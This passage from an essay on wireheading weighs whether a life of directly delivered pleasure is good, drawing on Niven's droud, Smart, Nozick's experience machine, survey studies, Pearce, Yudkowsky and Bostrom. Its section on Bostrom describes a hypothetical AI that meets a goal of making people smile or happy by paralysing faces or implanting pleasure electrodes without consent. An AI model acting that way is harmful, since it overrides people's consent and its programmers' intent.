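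The evidence for death by neglect is weaker than it looks. The rats that would have starved had less than an hour a day to eat. Tenants in Jennison's building can phone its supermarket to have food sent up, so an ordinary addict there would be more like a rat with food always in reach. Rats in the 2015 study received constant stimulation, fairly similar to the droud's continuous current, and did not waste away. The woman with the thalamic electrode neglected herself but survived. A droud might still kill someone if its effect were far stronger than any electrode's so far, which is roughly what Niven supposes.

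Even so, people have applied the fictional picture to real medicine. When Akin wrote his post, American regulators were considering a device that treats depression by stimulating the vagus nerve, which connects to various parts of the brain. He called it a low-grade droud, though he noted that it does not stimulate the pleasure centre directly. He led into the comparison by describing animals that would do nothing but push a lever.

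Niven was right that the current would be cheap. It costs almost nothing, since an ordinary phone charger can supply more than ten thousand times what one of Olds's rats readily pressed for. In *The Ringworld Engineers*, Niven concludes that a dealer can charge for the operation but has no hold over the customer afterwards, because the customer gets the pleasure from the household supply. The fiction departs from present medicine in its treatment of the operation. Implanting an electrode deep in the brain still takes a neurosurgical team, costs a great deal and risks bleeding and infection, and a slightly misplaced electrode may produce no pleasure at all.

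## Would a life of directly delivered pleasure be a good one?

Suppose surgeons solved these problems and could give anyone a wire that reliably produced strong pleasure. Would its users have good lives? Hedonism, in ethics, is the view that only pleasure and pain decide how well a life goes for the person living it. It leads to a short argument for wireheading:

1. A life goes well for a person only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain.
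2. With a wire, a person could have more pleasure over a lifetime, and no more pain, than in any ordinary life open to them.
3. So a life with the wire would be better for that person than any ordinary life.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject either the factual premise that a wire could do this or the value premise that only pleasure and pain matter. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on Utilitarianism.net, defends hedonism by arguing that people observe the goodness of pleasure directly, by feeling it. This is a good reason to think that pleasure is good, but a weaker reason to think that nothing else is.

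In an invented example, an ordinary person gets 2 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, or 160 in total. A wirehead gets 10 units a year but neglects to eat and dies after five years, with a total of only 50. A hedonist should therefore advise against using the wire as Niven's addicts do, since a neglectful user would have to survive more than 16 years to exceed 160 units. But a wirehead whom other people feed and wash for 80 years gets 800. Enough care therefore removes the practical objection that wireheads die of neglect. Anyone who still thinks the life with 800 units is worse than the one with 160 must believe that something besides pleasure matters.

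### Smart's electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was early to discuss Olds and Milner's rats in ethics. He defended utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, in *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (Smart, 1961). In the later edition, which forms half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he imagines a bald man of the future with electrodes in his skull that separately produce the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends many more at the switch that controls them. Smart is inclined to object that men were made for higher things, but he recognizes that they evolved and weren't made for a purpose.

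Hedonists could already argue that poetry is better than simple games. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, held that the game of push-pin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. But poetry is more "fecund", his word for pleasures that lead to further pleasures. People tire of push-pin, while poetry can interest them for life and make them more sensitive to others. Smart sees that this defence fails against the electrode, whose pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat that it needn't lead to anything else. He considers the danger that users would neglect everything and humanity would die out, then sets it aside by supposing that they do their full share of work and use the electrodes in the evening. He thinks a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory society.

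Smart hesitates to call the electrode operator happy, although the man is contented and enjoying himself. To call people happy, he argues, is partly to approve of their state and to welcome the prospect of being in it. Most of us don't want to become electrode operators, even if we know we would be perfectly satisfied afterwards. Smart had felt a similar conflict when buying a ticket for a mountain cable car. He knew he would soon regret it, yet he would have been annoyed if anyone had refused to sell it to him.

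This explains the hesitation over the word, but it doesn't show whether to accept the wire. Dread beforehand is poor evidence if it will vanish once the current starts, and so is satisfaction afterwards, because the wire might make a person satisfied with anything. Smart didn't expect an argument to settle the matter, because he thought that basic moral principles express attitudes and that two clear-headed utilitarians could differ here.

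Smart also puts the non-hedonist's view into rough algebra. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are higher than others, and Smart suggests that value for Mill is something like x × y × z, where x is how pleasant an experience is and the other letters stand for its other good qualities. G. E. Moore thought that knowledge has value apart from any pleasure it brings, so his formula is more like (x + 1) × y × z. A wirehead does badly on both formulas, because if x is 1,000 but y is zero, the product is zero. Someone can therefore accept that the wire gives enormous pleasure, and that pleasure matters, and still think the life is worth very little.

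### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism uses a different device. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that people think they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank with electrodes attached. Users choose their experiences in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which users enter for life and forget entering. Friendly aliens offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

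Most people say they would refuse the machine, even though it would give them more pleasure. The best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for people in itself, in which case hedonism is false. Their refusal doesn't prove this, though. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should.

The experience machine supplies a full but unreal life, whereas the wire supplies pleasure with almost no content, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. The machine's user is deceived, since she believes she has written a novel when she hasn't. A wirehead needn't believe anything false. Louis Wu, for example, knew that his joy came from a wall socket. Emptiness is a stronger objection to the wire, because a wirehead has only the feeling, while the machine's user seems to have conversations, plans and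 surprises. Inactivity is an objection to both, though it doesn't apply to Smart's evening user for most of the day.

Whether people lose their autonomy to directly delivered pleasure depends on how they started and whether they can stop. Nozick's user chooses the machine freely but then forgets the choice, so she can't reconsider it. A wirehead may have second thoughts but be unable to act on them, which is why Louis needed a timer. The tasp's targets never chose to be stimulated.

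Some philosophers have tried to isolate the objection that the machine's experiences are false. Roger Crisp asks readers to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one full of real achievements and the other spent in the machine. A hedonist has to rate them equally. In *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked people to make a similar choice for a stranger, and more than 90 percent picked the real life. But they couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. The comparison also doesn't apply to wireheading, because no ordinary life feels like it, so the case against wireheading has to rest on emptiness, inactivity or lost autonomy.

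### Are people just attached to the life they have?

The philosopher Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84 percent of participants turned down Nozick's original offer. About a third of those who refused ignored part of the description, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, best explains the usual refusal.

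Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked participants to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and to decide whether to leave. If they valued reality for its own sake, they should want to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 percent chose reality, but that figure appears to come from a version in which the real life was a prison sentence, which would give anyone a good reason to stay in the machine.

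Weijers's own test is more informative. He asked what would be best for a stranger who had spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed most of her best experiences there, and 55 percent chose the machine. That is much higher than the earlier 16 percent, but the scenario changed both the person affected and her history at once. With 82 participants, 55 percent is also hard to distinguish from an even split. Bias probably explains many of the original refusals, but nearly half the participants still chose reality after Weijers had reduced that bias.

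Concern for other people may also explain some refusals to plug in. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a 2018 talk, Weijers reported that 42 percent of participants would plug in by themselves, and 68 percent would if their friends and family had their own machines. The hedonist argument is only about what is good for the user, and a parent who refuses the machine for her children's sake may still believe that it would give her the better life.

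Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with an "experience pill" and with a pill that improves overall functioning. The machine was accepted by 29 percent of participants and the experience pill by 53 percent. Taking a pill also changes a person's life, so a preference for the status quo can't explain the whole difference, though a pill is more familiar than a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two offers test different things. The pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, so someone who takes it stays in contact with reality but gives up feelings that suit the situation.

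That makes the pill a worse test of Nozick's argument but a better guide to wireheading, since a wire also leaves people in the real world. On this evidence, people object less to artificial pleasure than to an artificial world. But the pill doesn't confine anyone to an armchair, and none of these studies asked about a life of almost nothing but pleasure. The studies also can't show that hedonism is true. If bias explains why people refuse the machine, hedonists have one less objection to answer, but they still need a reason to think that only pleasure matters.

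### What if wireheads don't enjoy it?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2010) suggests in *Are wireheads happy?* that wireheads may want the current without liking it. He compares the wire to Pringles. He rarely wants them and likes dozens of other foods better, but after eating one he badly wants another, even though they taste no better than before. Someone who paid a black-market surgeon for a wire might likewise end up unhappy, with only an overwhelming urge to keep the current on.

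This is a serious objection for many real electrodes, as Heath's patients suggest. In the invented example, a person who seems to have 800 units might have almost none.

But the objection depends on where the electrode goes. It would no longer apply if researchers found a way to produce real liking, and drug injections that increase rats' liking for sugar suggest that this isn't impossible. Alexander himself warns that a society devoted entirely to liking would differ from wireheading only in where the probe sits in the brain. His argument is a reason to distrust existing electrodes, but it doesn't settle whether people should want one that produces real liking.

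### Could everyone be happier without a wire?

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. He thinks the experiments with self-stimulating rats have given this idea a bad name. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, Pearce calls electrodes and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He would rather change the genes that determine a person's hedonic set-point, the level to which mood tends to return after good or bad events.

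Pearce's plan keeps people's feelings responsive to events. Suppose a burnt hand now feels like −4 and good news like 4. If a genetic change adds 10 to both, they become 6 and 14. The burn no longer hurts, but it still feels much worse than the good news, so the person has a reason to avoid the stove. Pearce calls such differences "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". A droud would remove them by making everything feel equally wonderful, so its user would have no reason to get up.

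Nobody knows whether a small drop in happiness could warn people of injury as well as pain does. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 2025 interview with William Joy, Pearce points to Jo Cameron, a woman with an unusually high happiness set-point, and says researchers should study people like her for hidden drawbacks. One known drawback is that Cameron feels very little pain and has burned herself without noticing. Her case shows that a cheerful life without much pain is possible, but not that a milder signal would protect the body as well.

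Pearce also thinks people would survive this change in a way they wouldn't survive uniform bliss. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), he discusses utilitronium, imagined matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He argues that if someone converted your body into it, the bliss wouldn't seem to be yours, whereas a higher set-point would leave most of your memories, values and preferences intact. In the 2025 interview he says a higher set-point needn't change anyone's relationships either, then admits that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. He expects the real changes to be beyond imagination, and says "archaic humans" should be "reprogrammed or retired". The continuity that makes his proposal attractive may therefore last only through its first stage.

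A pure hedonist has no deep reason to prefer gradients. A varied life that averages 7 units of pleasure a year for 80 years totals 560, well short of the cared-for wirehead's 800. Gradients might work better in practice, because people who respond to events can look after one another, but this repeats Bentham's defence of poetry. Pearce can avoid the comparison because he is a negative utilitarian who puts preventing suffering first and uses happiness only to break ties. Other people who prefer his society to the wire probably value something besides total pleasure, such as understanding what happens to them and caring about it.

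### Is happiness all that people value?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people value things other than pleasure. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would never take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the science, and was surprised when this did not change Yudkowsky's mind.

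Yudkowsky accepts that discovery makes scientists happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason for pursuing it. People can value something both for itself and for its effects. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only thing that counts, not just that it plays a part, or even the largest part, in every decision.

Yudkowsky does not think that facts matter without anyone to enjoy them, either. He would see no value in a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room. For him, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. This resembles Smart's formula for Mill, with real discovery and joy as the factors. The pill supplies only the joy, and the wire does much the same without even the impression of a discovery. Yudkowsky also cares whether people reach a good state through their own efforts,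 so in his view a hidden manipulator could make the future worse even if nobody ever noticed.

Stock could answer that Yudkowsky is just attached to the life he knows. Yudkowsky says he would refuse a simulated life even if he could forget having entered it, but a person with a strong status quo bias would say the same. His conclusion is also about what he wants the future to contain, while hedonism about well-being concerns what is good for a particular person. A scientist might sensibly give up some well-being to make a real discovery. To refute hedonism, Yudkowsky would have to add that the real discovery also makes the scientist's own life go better.

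### Bostrom's two views of the wire

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has treated wireheading both as a disaster and as a possible part of utopia. The disaster appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of advanced AI, as an example of what he calls perverse instantiation, which an Effective Altruism Forum entry explains as an AI meeting its goal in a way its programmers didn't intend. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI with the goal of making people happy might implant electrodes in their pleasure centres and leave them on a permanent "bliss loop".

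A hedonist could ask what is wrong with this, provided the pleasure is real and lasts. One answer is that the programmers meant more than pleasure by "happy", and Smart took a similar view of the word. Another is that nobody agreed to the operation. Because the example raises both problems, a reader's horror at it doesn't show that a voluntary bliss loop would be bad.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do if AI could do everything better than they can. He views pleasure much more favorably here. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about the book, he says people are too quick to sneer at pleasure and might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. He says that raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing".

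He would also add what he calls experience texture, so that people enjoy contemplating beauty or truth instead of feeling pleasure about nothing. Then he would add artificial purpose. Golfers already accept an arbitrary goal and a rule against carrying the ball to the hole, and people in utopia could likewise set themselves challenges that forbid asking an AI for help. The first addition deals with emptiness and the second with inactivity.

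Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* treats safe wireheading as the worst case in a utopia, since anyone who found nothing else to do could still live in bliss. He describes a walk in the woods with the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of a great scientific discovery, all produced directly in the brain. Such a life wouldn't feel empty or meaningless. He thinks many people would still object that it is cheating, because the walker has neither had a child nor discovered anything. Technology can supply the feeling of meaning as easily as pleasure, so more of that feeling won't satisfy people who want it to be deserved.

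In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton (2024) replies in a review that this requires an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another, which the book doesn't give. The cared-for wirehead has 640 more units of pleasure than the ordinary person, but without such an account nobody can say how much lost meaning that would make up for.
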